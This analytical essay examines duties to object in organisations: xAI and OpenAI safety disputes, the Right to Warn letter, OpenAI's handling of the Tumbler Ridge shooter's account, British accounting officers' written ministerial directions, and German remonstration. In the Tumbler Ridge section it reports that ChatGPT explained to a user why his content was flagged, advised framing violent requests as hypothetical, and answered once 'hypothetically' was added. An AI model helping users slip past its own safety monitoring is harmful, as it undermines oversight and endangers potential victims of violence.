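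Kim makes no claim under subdivision (c) of section 1102.5, which covers refusal. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight refer once to his "protected refusal to participate in violations", but they describe no order that he refused. Kim complained, proposed alternatives, wrote a report and went to Musk while continuing to do his job. This probably helps him in court, because the section protects mistaken reports more readily than mistaken refusals.

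Even reasonable cause may be difficult to show. When Ba fired Kim, hardly any American law required safety tests for AI models, and Governor Newsom did not sign SB 53 until two weeks later. Kim's lawyers cite a federal offence of distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, but that offence requires knowing that the recipient intends to use the information for a violent crime, and a developer seldom knows this about a particular user. They also cite a passage of California's Government Code on guardrails and discrimination in AI, which reads more like a statement of principle than a rule a company could break.

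Kim's consumer protection argument seems stronger. He believed xAI was telling customers that Grok was safe and unbiased, and he had sent its lawyers a report finding that Grok discriminated. A reasonable employee could think xAI's claims misled buyers. If the court accepts that his reports were protected, California's presumption of retaliation should also help him, because both the August report and the September briefing fell within the 90 days before his dismissal.

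A safety employee fired today after the same complaints could also rely on SB 53. The act would help much more with complaints like Kim's biological warnings, because the employee could point to a danger instead of having to find a relevant explosives law. It would do little for complaints about the bias study, because racial discrimination by a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under the act.

### When two superiors disagree

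Suppose the chief executive has told staff to run all five biological tests, but the head of evaluations has a manager who tells her to certify completion after three. Both speak for the company, and the more senior instruction ordinarily prevails. But her manager controls her daily work and may claim that the chief executive has changed his mind. She may be insubordinate if she follows the older instruction, or may be helping her manager deceive the chief executive if she follows the newer one.

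A duty to object would give her a fairly easy way to resolve the conflict. She would have to tell the chief executive in writing that her manager's instruction departs from his, and ask which one applies. She wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or decide who had the better argument. The chief executive would then have to insist on all five tests or drop two himself, and couldn't later blame the manager for dropping them.

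Kim's situation was less clear because the directive he attributes to Musk was general, while Ba's decisions were specific. If Musk wanted "appropriate" testing and Ba sincerely believed that the existing tests were appropriate, Ba had not disobeyed anyone. According to Kim, Musk also wanted xAI's models to reject whatever he considered "woke". An employee who worried that this would damage the model would have been objecting to Musk, not appealing to him against Ba. A duty to report conflicting instructions therefore works best if the senior instruction, such as a list of tests in a safety framework, is specific enough to compare with the junior one.

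The duty would also put the employee at risk if the manager she reported could still dismiss her. Kim says this happened to him after he went to the company's top leadership on a Friday, and that by Monday night he had lost his laptop and his access to the company's systems.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance team and resigned in April 2024 because he lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its models became more capable. He later said OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence first, according to TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble*.

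OpenAI asked departing staff to promise in their exit papers that they would never criticise the company and would keep the promise secret. Staff who didn't sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. *The New York Times* put his stake at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up most of his family's wealth.

The news site *Vox* revealed the agreements in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision threatening to do so. *Vox* then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clauses, so it is still unclear whether he knew about them. OpenAI acknowledged the provision and withdrew it.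 The company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

The agreements also made resignation a less useful way to object. An evaluator who resigns over a dangerous release and then signs such an agreement can't tell her former colleagues, the board or the public why she left. The company also has the most leverage over its longest-serving staff, who have the most equity to lose and often know the most.

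Kokotajlo refused to sign a contract when he left OpenAI, which is different from refusing a directive at work. He was no longer risking his job, and nobody was asking him to certify anything. But he did accept a large financial risk to stay free to speak.

### The Right to Warn letter and what has changed since

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI company staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

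1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
2. to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. to let current and former staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets; and
4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

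OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. In October 2024 it published the policy on raising concerns that its staff use today. Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement clauses is similar to the first principle.

SB 53 partly addresses the signatories' main complaint by protecting warnings about certain dangers even when no law has been broken. But it might not have helped Kokotajlo, who wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, and a governance researcher might not count as a covered employee. SB 53 would also allow a developer to ask departing staff to give up public criticism, provided they remained free to go to the Attorney General.

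The fourth principle has made the least progress in the United States. European law protects some public disclosures after an authority has failed to act, but American reformers disagree about whether to propose even that. Companies reasonably object that a former employee who is wrong about the danger may publish something that helps competitors or criminals, and that the company can't retrieve it.

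### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother at home, and five students and an educator at a school. At least 25 other people were injured, and the attacker died by suicide. The following week, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had known since June 2025 about some of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT.

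Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises that report, which relied on anonymous sources. An automated system flagged descriptions of gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, some thought the messages pointed to a possible real attack and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the legal and internal standards. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the attack.

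OpenAI confirmed the ban and said it had not reported the account to the police because it had concluded that the account did not meet its standard for a report, "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company and its critics agree that OpenAI reviewed the account, banned it and told no one outside the company, but they disagree about why it told no one.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Financial Express attributes it to the company's leadership without naming anyone. New lawsuits reported in September allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies the claims. British Columbia is also suing the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI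 Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). If the allegation about Lehane's team is true, people responsible for the company's political interests overruled people whose job was to judge the danger. Otherwise, the decision may have been an honest disagreement about a difficult threshold for alerting the police.

### The threshold and what OpenAI changed

The word "imminent" may have mattered more than anyone's judgment of the messages. The attack happened almost eight months after the review, so even a reviewer who was certain the user would eventually shoot someone might have had to admit that the danger was not imminent in June. A manager who refused to call the police may therefore have applied the rule correctly, even if an employee who wanted to call them was right about the user.

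OpenAI has since changed its rules on referring users to the police. It says that it would report the first account under its new protocol if it discovered the account today (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). This is a significant concession, although it isn't an admission that the company misapplied the old rule. OpenAI also says that it has become better at detecting banned users who return. British Columbia's lawsuit, however, alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised.

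The attacker was a returning user who had opened a second account. Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* reviewed large parts of both accounts' history. He reported that ChatGPT explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged the earlier content and advised presenting violent requests as fictional or hypothetical. The chatbot sometimes refused, but Vennavally-Rao describes one case where it answered after the user added the word "hypothetically". OpenAI has declined to tell Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account. The staff who debated the first account in June may never have seen the second.

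It is not clear that a report would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. A warning from OpenAI might have led to another visit, a search or a longer seizure of guns, but an officer might also have read some violent messages, noted that the user claimed they were fiction and closed the file. OpenAI says that it has to balance the risk of violence with users' privacy and the distress of a police visit made on weak evidence. A low threshold would also mean reporting many people to the police who only write grim stories.

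### What a duty to object would have meant for the reviewers

The staff who wanted to call the police had already said so. A duty to object would have required them to put it in writing, perhaps in a short note recommending a report and giving their reasons. The person who overruled them might then have had to sign a reply. This record would probably have settled the present argument about who made the decision and why, though it would not have determined whether to call the police.

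Giving this duty to all twelve employees equally would have been unwise, because each could assume that someone else would write the note, especially in a busy week. It would be better to name one reviewer for each case and require that person to record the recommendation and any dissent.

A duty to go to the police directly would have been much harsher, because an employee would have had to give a foreign police force a user's private messages after the company had decided not to. Section 1102.5 probably wouldn't have protected her, because it covers suspected violations of state or federal law, and a Canadian user's talk of violence doesn't fit that description well. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the attack would have fallen below its casualty threshold anyway. A law could impose a duty to warn on the company, as British Columbia's lawsuit implies, but it would be unfair to impose it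 on a reviewer without far better protection.

### The cost and effect of each kind of objection

Refusal led to the clearest change in these disputes, but only with the help of publicity. OpenAI dropped its exit terms for hundreds of former employees soon after *Vox* published them. If nobody had written about Kokotajlo's refusal, he might have lost his equity, and the next person to leave might have been given the same terms. Refusing also turned out well for him financially, though he couldn't have known that at the time.

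Resigning can be less risky for someone with a strong reputation. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", as TheWrap quotes him. He joined Anthropic within weeks. A junior evaluator who resigned would be less likely to find a similar job and would get less attention. OpenAI announced a board committee on safety later that month, but it is impossible to say how much Leike's resignation contributed, because several other senior people had left and the exit agreements had just become a scandal.

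Resignation also removes the person most likely to object next time. If employees could satisfy a duty to object only by resigning, a company would gradually lose the people it most needed. Kim alleges that most of xAI's safety team left after Ba fired him. If so, those who remained had fewer colleagues to support them when they disagreed with a release.

Escalation appears risky and ineffective in these cases. Kim says it led to his dismissal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, has said a major reason was a memo he sent the board about weak security. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. The employees who argued for calling the police in June 2025 don't appear to have suffered for it, but they lost the argument.

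These examples probably make escalation look worse than it is, because outsiders mostly learn of it when it fails, whereas they can see any public warning. If an evaluator tells the chief executive that two tests are missing and he orders them the same day, no journalist or court will hear about it.

The Right to Warn letter shows how a public warning can carry less risk for each person. Thirteen people shared the attention, and those who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. As a result, readers couldn't check the anonymous signatories' roles or experience. California and the sponsors of the federal bill later adopted some of the letter's ideas, but they might have done so without it.

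Individual disputes are weak evidence of whether ordinary staff know how to raise a concern and trust the people who would receive it. A survey could measure this, but the results would depend heavily on who recruited the participants. A company can reach all its staff, but those who distrust its hotline may also distrust its promise that the survey is anonymous. An outside campaign group may seem safer to them, but it would tend to reach people who are already worried. A useful survey would need separate questions on whether staff know the reporting channel exists, would use it, and expect it to change a decision. Kim knew whom to tell and told him, so xAI's arrangements would have looked successful in a survey that covered only awareness.

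## British accounting officers and written ministerial directions

None of the staff who objected at xAI or OpenAI appears to have had a formal duty to do so, and nobody who overruled them had to take responsibility in writing. British government departments have both requirements when public money is at stake. A department's accounting officer must object if a minister's proposal fails any of four standards. A minister who wants to go ahead anyway must give a written direction, a formal order that makes the minister responsible for the decision. The accounting officer must then carry it out, provided it is lawful, and send the papers to Parliament.

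The rules are in the Treasury's handbook on public spending, *Managing Public Money*, whose current version dates from 2026 (HM Treasury, 2026). govukdiff (2026), which tracks changes to government web pages, shows that the April revision added guidance on unusual spending to chapter 2 and an annex. It lists no change to chapter 3, on accounting officers, so the 2025 text of that chapter (HM Treasury, 2025) probably still applies.

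### Who accounting officers are and why they answer to Parliament

Every central government organisation must have an accounting officer. In each department, the Treasury appoints the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. The permanent secretary then normally appoints the heads of the department's agencies as accounting officers of their agencies.

The post of accounting officer grew out of Parliament's efforts in the 1860s to find out how the money it voted was spent. The House of Commons set up the Public Accounts Committee in 1861. An 1866 act required departments to produce yearly accounts for the Comptroller and Auditor General, who is independent of ministers and now heads the National Audit Office. Someone in each department had to sign and explain these accounts. At first this was often a finance official, but in the 1920s the Treasury settled on the permanent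 secretary, who had authority over the people spending the money.

Yong (2026), in *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, explains that British constitutional doctrine makes ministers responsible to Parliament and gives civil servants the primary duty of supporting ministers. The accounting officer is a partial exception, because this official must answer for spending that a minister decided on. Ministers change jobs often and may gain votes from a project whose costs fall due after they leave, so the committee wants to question someone who ran the organisation and saw the figures.

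The responsibility is personal in that the officer can't pass it to anyone else. HM Treasury requires the officer to sign the accounts and to make the final judgement on each proposal, even when another department supplied the analysis. A deputy who stands in during a long absence becomes responsible to Parliament in their own right, and the absent officer doesn't have to ratify the deputy's decisions. At a Public Accounts Committee hearing, an accounting officer must take responsibility for the organisation's business even if the events happened before they were appointed. The committee can't fine or dismiss anyone, and the usual penalty is unpleasant questioning and a critical report.

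### The four standards

Suppose an education minister wants to spend £40 million on putting an air-quality monitor in every classroom by September, in order to find the rooms with bad ventilation. The permanent secretary has to compare this plan with four standards, which HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026) restates:

1. Regularity requires a sufficient legal basis, authority from Parliament, the Treasury's consent and room in the agreed budget. The plan would fail if no law allowed the department to buy equipment for schools.
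2. Propriety requires high standards of public conduct and respect for Parliament's expectations, including promises made to it. The plan would fail if the minister had promised MPs an open competition and then picked a supplier privately.
3. Value for money requires the plan to achieve the minister's stated objectives at good value for the government's finances as a whole, compared with the alternatives or with doing nothing. The plan would fail if portable monitors, moved from room to room, could find the same bad rooms for £4 million.
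4. Feasibility requires that the department can carry out the plan accurately, sustainably and on time with the resources it has. The plan would fail if manufacturers could supply only half the monitors by September.

A permanent secretary who thinks the £40 million would do more good as teachers' pay can say so in ordinary advice, but that isn't a ground for a formal objection. According to HM Treasury's *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026), a letter to all accounting officers, they should judge value for money against the explicit objectives that ministers set. This keeps unelected officials from choosing the policy, but it also lets ministers get a weak plan approved by rewriting the objective. If the aim becomes "a monitor in every classroom", the cheap portable monitors no longer achieve it. Accounting officers must also consider the government's finances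 as a whole, which limits ministers' ability to do this, though probably not by much.

Some of the standards are easier for an outsider to check than others. A lawyer can look up whether Parliament authorised a payment, but a scheme's value for money depends on a forecast, and two honest officials may disagree about it. The British rules therefore make one named person decide. The practical test is whether that person could justify the spending if asked.

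### From assessment to published direction

The permanent secretary would probably start with an accounting officer assessment, a written comparison of the plan with the four standards. HM Treasury requires one for projects in the Government Major Projects Portfolio, the central list of the largest and riskiest projects, and recommends one for other significant proposals that are novel and contentious. The department's senior finance official must sign the draft first. The assessment must summarise the evidence on value for money, and it can record where officials lacked information or time.

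If the plan fails a standard, the officer must tell the minister, and they should look for a change that would make it pass. Buying portable monitors, for example, might settle the dispute quickly. If the minister insists on the original plan, the officer has to ask the department's senior minister for a written direction. The request has no set form, but it must specify which standard the plan fails. It is good practice to discuss the request with the Treasury first. Even if the Treasury consents to the spending, the officer still needs a direction, because consent doesn't improve the plan's value for money.

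The minister can drop the plan, amend it or sign the direction. An oral order isn't enough unless the minister promptly confirms it in writing. The exchange can be friendly. In 2018 the permanent secretary of the Department for Education worried that preparations for T-levels, new technical qualifications, were too rushed. *Ministerial Directions*, a page of examples on a reference site for civil servants, quotes his letter telling the minister that it was "perfectly proper for you to bring other considerations to bear", since the government gave the programme a high priority.

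Once the direction arrives, the officer must follow it "without further ado". The officer must also promptly send the request, the direction and any other relevant papers to the Public Accounts Committee, the department's select committee, the Comptroller and Auditor General, and the Treasury Officer of Accounts, who oversees these rules. *Ministerial Directions*, the government's official list, states that since 2011 there has been a presumption in favour of publishing directions. According to the Cabinet Manual, as quoted by the Institute for Government, a think tank, the department should publish the direction immediately when Parliament isn't sitting because of an election.

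Publication of a direction can wait if secrecy is in the public interest. For example, a company's creditors might demand their money at once if they learned that the government was rescuing it against official advice. The same committees and officials still receive the papers, along with an explanation of when the need for secrecy should end, so a minister shouldn't be able to hide a direction from the auditor.

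The committee may then hold a public hearing, which the Treasury Officer of Accounts also attends. Most hearings concern value-for-money studies by the National Audit Office, which tries to agree the text with the department beforehand to avoid disputes about the facts at the hearing. The accounting officer may have to explain the minister's course of action. The government normally replies to the committee's report in about two months, accepting or rejecting each recommendation.

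### When responsibility moves to the minister

The accounting officer is accountable for the spending until the minister signs a direction. If the permanent secretary privately considers the classroom monitors a waste but lets the purchase go ahead, telling the committee that the minister wanted it is a poor answer, since the rules provided a way to object. With a direction, the officer can show the committee the objection and the order that overruled it. An expert quoted by Civil Service World describes the direction as protection for permanent secretaries when they appear before a select committee.

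This makes objecting the safer choice for the official, at least in front of Parliament. The minister has a reason to avoid signing a direction, because opponents can quote it if the project fails. That risk matters little to a minister who is confident about the plan, but it gives one who hoped to blame officials later a reason to reconsider. These incentives depend very little on the committee's ability to punish anyone.

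The duty to comply follows from the same division of responsibility. Judging value for money often means weighing a cost against something voters care about, and voters can remove ministers but not permanent secretaries. If accounting officers could stop every scheme they considered wasteful, they would be making decisions that belong to ministers. They must object to such a scheme but cannot veto it. Their objection forces the minister to decide openly, and they can then carry out the order without pretending to agree with it.

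Under HM Treasury guidance, an accounting officer who has received a direction should bring the policy back into line with the standards as soon as possible, check at suitable stages whether the minister still supports the direction, and consider asking for a new one if the scheme changes. For example, a direction to spend £40 million on monitors wouldn't automatically cover a later decision to spend £90 million.

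Public bodies with their own boards use a variation on this procedure. The accounting officer is usually also a board member and must vote against a proposal that would conflict with their personal responsibilities, not just abstain. If the board is considering something that falls short of the standards, the officer follows a similar procedure set out in the body's framework document, the agreement on how it works with its parent department.

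### If the proposal is illegal

HM Treasury states that a ministerial direction does not permit unlawful action or protect against a court finding that the action was unlawful. A direction also does not make irregular or improper spending regular or proper. HM Treasury adds that the department must record such spending in its annual accounts, and that a large enough amount can lead the auditor to qualify the accounts, which is a formal warning that something is wrong.

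In practice, officials sometimes carry out directions on spending that is irregular, for example because it would exceed a budget that Parliament can later increase. The rules are less clear about what an officer should do if ordered to break the general law. Under them, the direction is no defence, but there is no separate procedure for refusing. The Civil Service Code requires officials to comply with the law, and under it those who can't resolve a concern and feel unable to carry out their instructions will have to resign. Under German law, by contrast, officials don't have to obey orders to commit a crime.

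Many disputes will be about whether the proposal is illegal at all. HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a letter sent to ministers in September 2026, says that it can be right to act despite a high legal risk, as long as there is a "tenable legal argument". A day later, the Attorney General's Office issued *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (2026) for government lawyers. According to Solicitors Journal's *Attorney General provides lawyers with new guidance*, the guidance treats a decision as unlawful only where no tenable argument supports it, and says that ministers must have a clear and full assessment of the risk.

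Suppose government lawyers give the classroom purchase a 20% chance of surviving a legal challenge. Under the new guidance, the minister may properly go ahead. But the accounting officer still has to decide personally whether the legal basis is "sufficient", and could reasonably decide that a 20% chance is not. The guidance and the spending rules don't formally conflict, because the minister could issue a direction on regularity and then argue the case in court. Still, an officer who asked for a direction would now be going against a message from the top of government that high legal risk is acceptable.

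The Institute for Government's *New government, new legal risk guidance* notes that the previous guidance treated relying on a merely tenable argument, with which the government would usually lose, as a last resort. It says the new guidance may have minimal practical effect on lawyers, and it warns ministers not to think they can safely ignore the law.

Yong is more pessimistic about how much officials could do against a government determined to weaken democratic institutions. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, and his adviser Dominic Cummings discussed ignoring an act that required Johnson to ask for a Brexit extension. Helen MacNamara, a senior official, warned them that the civil service wouldn't protect them from the police, and Johnson eventually sent the letter. Yong points out that officials also strained to help the same government in other disputes. He expects "responsiveness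 and eventual capitulation" from officials if a government is set on weakening those institutions. The accounting officer procedure is a fairly weak safeguard here because it depends on a minister who minds being on record.

### The Pergau Dam

The best-known direction concerned a hydroelectric dam on the Pergau river in northern Malaysia. In the late 1980s Britain was negotiating a large arms sale to Malaysia, and in 1988 the defence secretary signed a document linking arms purchases to aid. The government later said it had cut the link. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, nevertheless offered Malaysia aid for the dam in 1989. British companies were to build it, and their price rose soon after the offer.

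Tim Lankester was the permanent secretary of the Overseas Development Administration, which ran the aid budget. His economists concluded that Malaysia could generate the same electricity much more cheaply, mainly from gas, and that Malaysian consumers would pay the difference. In 1991 he told ministers that, as accounting officer, he could not justify the spending. Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, thought that breaking Thatcher's promise would damage relations with Malaysia and British exports, and John Major, who had succeeded her, agreed. Hurd gave Lankester a written direction. Lankester complied, and Britain committed about £234 million.

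The objection attracted wide attention only after the National Audit Office reported on the dam in October 1993. The Public Accounts Committee questioned Lankester in early 1994, and the World Development Movement, a campaign group, asked the High Court to review the decision. That November the court ruled that the aid was unlawful. A 1980 act let the foreign secretary give aid to promote a country's development. The judges accepted that he could also consider politics and trade once a project had a genuine development purpose, but they held that the dam was too economically unsound to have such a purpose.

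Lankester had objected that the dam was a bad use of money, not that it was illegal. The court linked value for money to legality because Parliament had authorised spending only for development, and a sufficiently wasteful dam didn't count. An objection on value for money can therefore point to a legal problem that nobody has noticed. An officer who finds that a project can't achieve its purpose should probably also ask a lawyer whether the spending power depends on that purpose.

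The dam went into operation despite his objection, and the government honoured its agreement with Malaysia using money from outside the aid budget. But his advice gave the auditors, MPs and judges a clear record, made at the time, of what ministers had known. Without it, the campaigners would have had a much harder case.

### Kids Company

In June 2015, Richard Heaton, the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, objected to a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a London charity for vulnerable children. The charity was running out of money and proposed to restructure. Heaton doubted that the grant would be value for money, partly because the charity had failed to meet conditions on earlier funding. Two ministers, Matthew Hancock and Oliver Letwin, directed him to pay, arguing that the restructuring deserved a chance. The department paid the grant on July 30, and the charity closed on August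 5.

The charity's collapse alone doesn't show that Heaton was right. On the day of the payment, news broke that the police were investigating allegations of abuse connected with the charity, and other donors withdrew. The police found no evidence of crime. In 2021 a High Court judge refused to ban the trustees from running companies and thought that the restructuring would probably have succeeded without the allegations. The ministers may have taken a reasonable risk that went wrong for a reason neither they nor Heaton had foreseen. Heaton may also have been right that the evidence didn't justify the grant.

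The National Audit Office found that central government had given the charity at least £42 million over the years, even though officials repeatedly raised concerns about its finances and the evidence for its results. Those grants went ahead without a published direction. If the doubts were serious enough to seek a direction in 2015, it is hard to see why no accounting officer had sought one for any of the earlier grants.

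### The Rwanda asylum scheme

In April 2022 the government announced a plan to deter people from crossing the English Channel in small boats. Some people who arrived in Britain without permission would be sent to Rwanda, which would consider their asylum claims. Matthew Rycroft, the permanent secretary of the Home Office, was satisfied that the policy was regular, proper and feasible. But he wrote to Priti Patel, the home secretary, that there wasn't enough evidence that it would deter enough people to be value for money. She replied with a direction to proceed, saying that it would be imprudent to let the lack of precise modelling delay action. The department published both letters within days.

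Rycroft objected that nobody could show the scheme would work, not that it would fail. Under De George's conditions, missing evidence weakens an employee's obligation to speak. But an accounting officer has to ask whether the evidence supports the spending, so a lack of evidence can be the reason to object. The accounting officer's rule seems much better for decisions under uncertainty. Patel's answer was also serious, because a new kind of deterrent can't have a track record, and a government that waited for one would never try anything new.

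Judges stopped the first flight to Rwanda in June 2022. In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful because of a real risk that Rwanda would send refugees back to countries where they faced persecution. Parliament then passed an act declaring Rwanda safe, but a new government cancelled the scheme in July 2024. The new government said the scheme had cost about £700 million, including £290 million paid to Rwanda, and that only four people had gone there, all voluntarily. These figures can't prove that the scheme would have failed as a deterrent if flights had begun.

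In the Pergau case, the accounting officer objected on value for money, and a court later found the funding unlawful. Something similar happened in 2010, when the permanent secretary of the communities department obtained a direction on new unitary councils and the High Court later quashed the orders for Exeter and Norwich. These are a few famous cases, so they don't show that most directions end in court. They do suggest that a direction is a reason to recheck the legal advice, even when the officer has signed off on regularity.

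### How often ministers give directions

Directions are rare. Civil Service World counted 54 over two decades in an article written after the 2010 election. The official list has none published from 2011 to 2014 and no heading for 2017, but it has a heading for every year from 2018 to 2026. An undated answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, apparently from about 2021, put the total published since April 2011 at 41, with 38 of them requested by permanent secretaries or their acting replacements.

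Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* gives the counts for 2018 to 2020, and the earlier article in the same publication gives those for 1992 and 2010.

| Period | Directions | What is known of the reasons |
|---|---:|---|
| 1992 | 5 | Election year |
| 2010 | 5 | Election year; included the unitary councils |
| 2011–2014 | None published | |
| 2018 | 7 | Included T-levels, the first on feasibility; Brexit preparations also raised numbers |
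| 2019 | 5 | Brexit preparations continued |
| 2020 | 19 | Mostly support for businesses during the pandemic |

No year between 1990 and 2022 except 2020 appears to have had more than nine directions. The business secretary issued most of the 2020 directions, including six published in June, because officials couldn't show that emergency schemes would be value for money. Others let the health and welfare departments exceed their spending limits, which is a problem of regularity. The pandemic made both kinds of objection easier because officials had no time to collect the normal evidence, ministers had an obvious reason to act anyway, and requesting a direction implied little criticism of anyone.

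The standards still applied, and HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) confirms that accounting officers remain responsible for all four in an emergency. Under the handbook, they compare the proposal with realistic alternatives, including doing nothing. An officer could therefore approve a plan that might waste a third of its money if the alternative was mass bankruptcy, or ask for a direction if the comparison was too uncertain to defend.

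The published totals leave out confidential directions. In November 2024 the Treasury said that no directions had been published since the change of government that July (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*). In 2026 the Treasury was asked whether there had been any confidential ones, and Murray replied on its behalf that it doesn't publish that information (Murray 2026, *Ministerial Powers*). The number is probably small, but no one other than the recipients can check.

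### What a low count could mean

The procedure might have worked very well in a year with only two directions. The Institute for Government says that ministers who hear that a policy may be poor value or impractical normally choose another option. If the education minister drops the fixed monitors because a direction would look bad in the newspapers, the threat of a direction has saved £36 million, but the number of directions issued stays at zero. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, called the direction the "nuclear option", and such an option can deter ministers without being used.

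The minister and the official may also have settled the matter privately by reducing the scheme, adding a pilot or writing a new objective. Such compromises sometimes improve the policy and sometimes only the paperwork, and the public can't tell which because there is no direction to read. When accounting officers haven't asked for a direction but the risk of failing a standard remains high, they can take the milder step of publishing a summary of their assessment or writing to the Public Accounts Committee.

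One risk is that officials see a problem and don't object. Permanent secretaries work closely with ministers and need their trust, so they may not want to damage the relationship with a formal dispute over one project. Ministers can also make their work difficult. In September 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng removed Tom Scholar, the Treasury's permanent secretary, within days of becoming chancellor. The dismissal reminded other officials that their jobs depended partly on politicians, though it wasn't over a direction. The handbook requires accounting officers to object but gives them no special protection from removal.

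The careers of the best-known objectors suggest that the fear may be exaggerated. Lankester went on to run the Department for Education, and Heaton moved to the top job at the Ministry of Justice soon after the Kids Company direction. Rycroft remained at the Home Office until 2025. However, these men were already at the top of their profession. They also used a procedure that every minister knows about, so their objections looked like part of the job. These examples also leave out officials who decided that objecting was too dangerous.

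The files could show which explanation is right. An auditor could read the advice ministers received before twenty failed projects and check whether officials had seen the problem. If officials gave clear warnings and the projects went ahead without a direction, the low count reflects reluctance. If the files contain many proposals that ministers amended or abandoned after a warning, deterrence is the better explanation. Both probably happen, in proportions that may differ between departments.

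### The National Audit Office's criticism and the government's response

In a February 2016 report on accountability, the National Audit Office concluded that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers about the feasibility and value for money of new policies. One reason was a belief that standing up to ministers would harm an official's career. The report also found that the incentives to protect value for money were weak compared with the daily pressure to satisfy ministers.

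The Public Accounts Committee took up the complaint, and the government agreed to make accounting officers' reasoning more visible. Departments must now write an assessment of each project in the major projects portfolio when the accounting officer approves its outline business case, and another if the costs, benefits, timetable or risks depart from what the officer approved. They must publish a summary, or send it confidentially to the committee's chair and the auditor if publication has to wait.

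This was a sensible response to part of the problem. An official who has to publish a summary will find it harder to ignore a doubt, and asking awkward questions becomes routine instead of an act of defiance. But the same official writes the assessment and could describe a serious doubt as a "manageable risk". Publication also did not change who influences the official's next appointment, which was the incentive the auditors had identified.

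Recent changes make an accounting officer's willingness to object more important. Under the April 2026 reforms, most departments can spend larger sums without asking the Treasury, and departments and their accounting officers have the "greater part of responsibility" for maintaining the standards. The Treasury will examine fewer individual proposals but participate more in departments' internal committees and see more of their management information. This could speed up government and make it clearer who was responsible for a mistake. It also removes an outside check on some proposals, so an accounting officer who keeps quiet is more likely to be the last official who could have objected.

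The auditors still think departments make too little use of expert financial advice. Gareth Davies, the Comptroller and Auditor General, planned to say in a February 2026 speech that there was significant scope to integrate it better into decisions, according to the National Audit Office's preview, *Step change needed in government financial management*. An accounting officer can object to a bad estimate only if someone in the department has noticed that it is bad and feels able to say so.

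## Officials who answer for lawfulness in Germany and the United States

The British duty to object falls on one senior official in each public body. Germany gives a similar duty to every civil servant, but only for doubts about whether an order is lawful. The United States makes some officials personally repay unlawful payments, but Congress lets them ask an outsider for a ruling before they approve a payment.

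### The German procedure

German officials bear full personal responsibility for the lawfulness of their official acts. Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act sets out this duty for federal officials, and section 36 of the Civil Servants Status Act has nearly the same rules for state and municipal officials. Officials must also carry out their superiors' orders, and a procedure called *Remonstration* resolves the conflict between the two duties when an order appears unlawful.

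Suppose a city's planning chief tells a building official to approve a warehouse, and she thinks the zoning plan forbids it.

1. She must promptly tell the planning chief, her immediate superior, that she doubts the order is lawful.
2. If he maintains the order and she still has doubts, she must go to the next superior.
3. If the next superior confirms the order, she must approve the warehouse. She can demand the confirmation in writing.
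4. The superior who confirmed the order then takes over her responsibility for the approval.

When a German official objects to an order as unlawful, responsibility passes to her superiors only after she has raised the objection with both her immediate superior and the next one up, according to *Informations- und Fragerecht eines Abgeordneten bezüglich Remonstrationen von Beamten* (2021), a paper by the German parliament's research service. If a city official objects to issuing a permit but gives up after the planning chief overrules her, she is still responsible for the permit. She could face disciplinary proceedings, and the city could claim compensation from her if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

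Even official guidance can be unclear on this point. A leaflet for teachers on the website of the Bezirksregierung Münster, a regional authority, says that a teacher whose head upholds an order "can" turn to the next level. A teacher who took this as optional might stop after objecting to the head and wrongly believe that the head was now responsible.

The procedure is shorter in emergencies. If delay would be dangerous and the next superior can't decide in time, the official must carry out the immediate superior's order at once, and responsibility shifts as if the higher superior had confirmed the order. This could apply to an order to demolish a wall that may collapse tonight, but a politician's wish to announce the warehouse tomorrow would not normally be enough.

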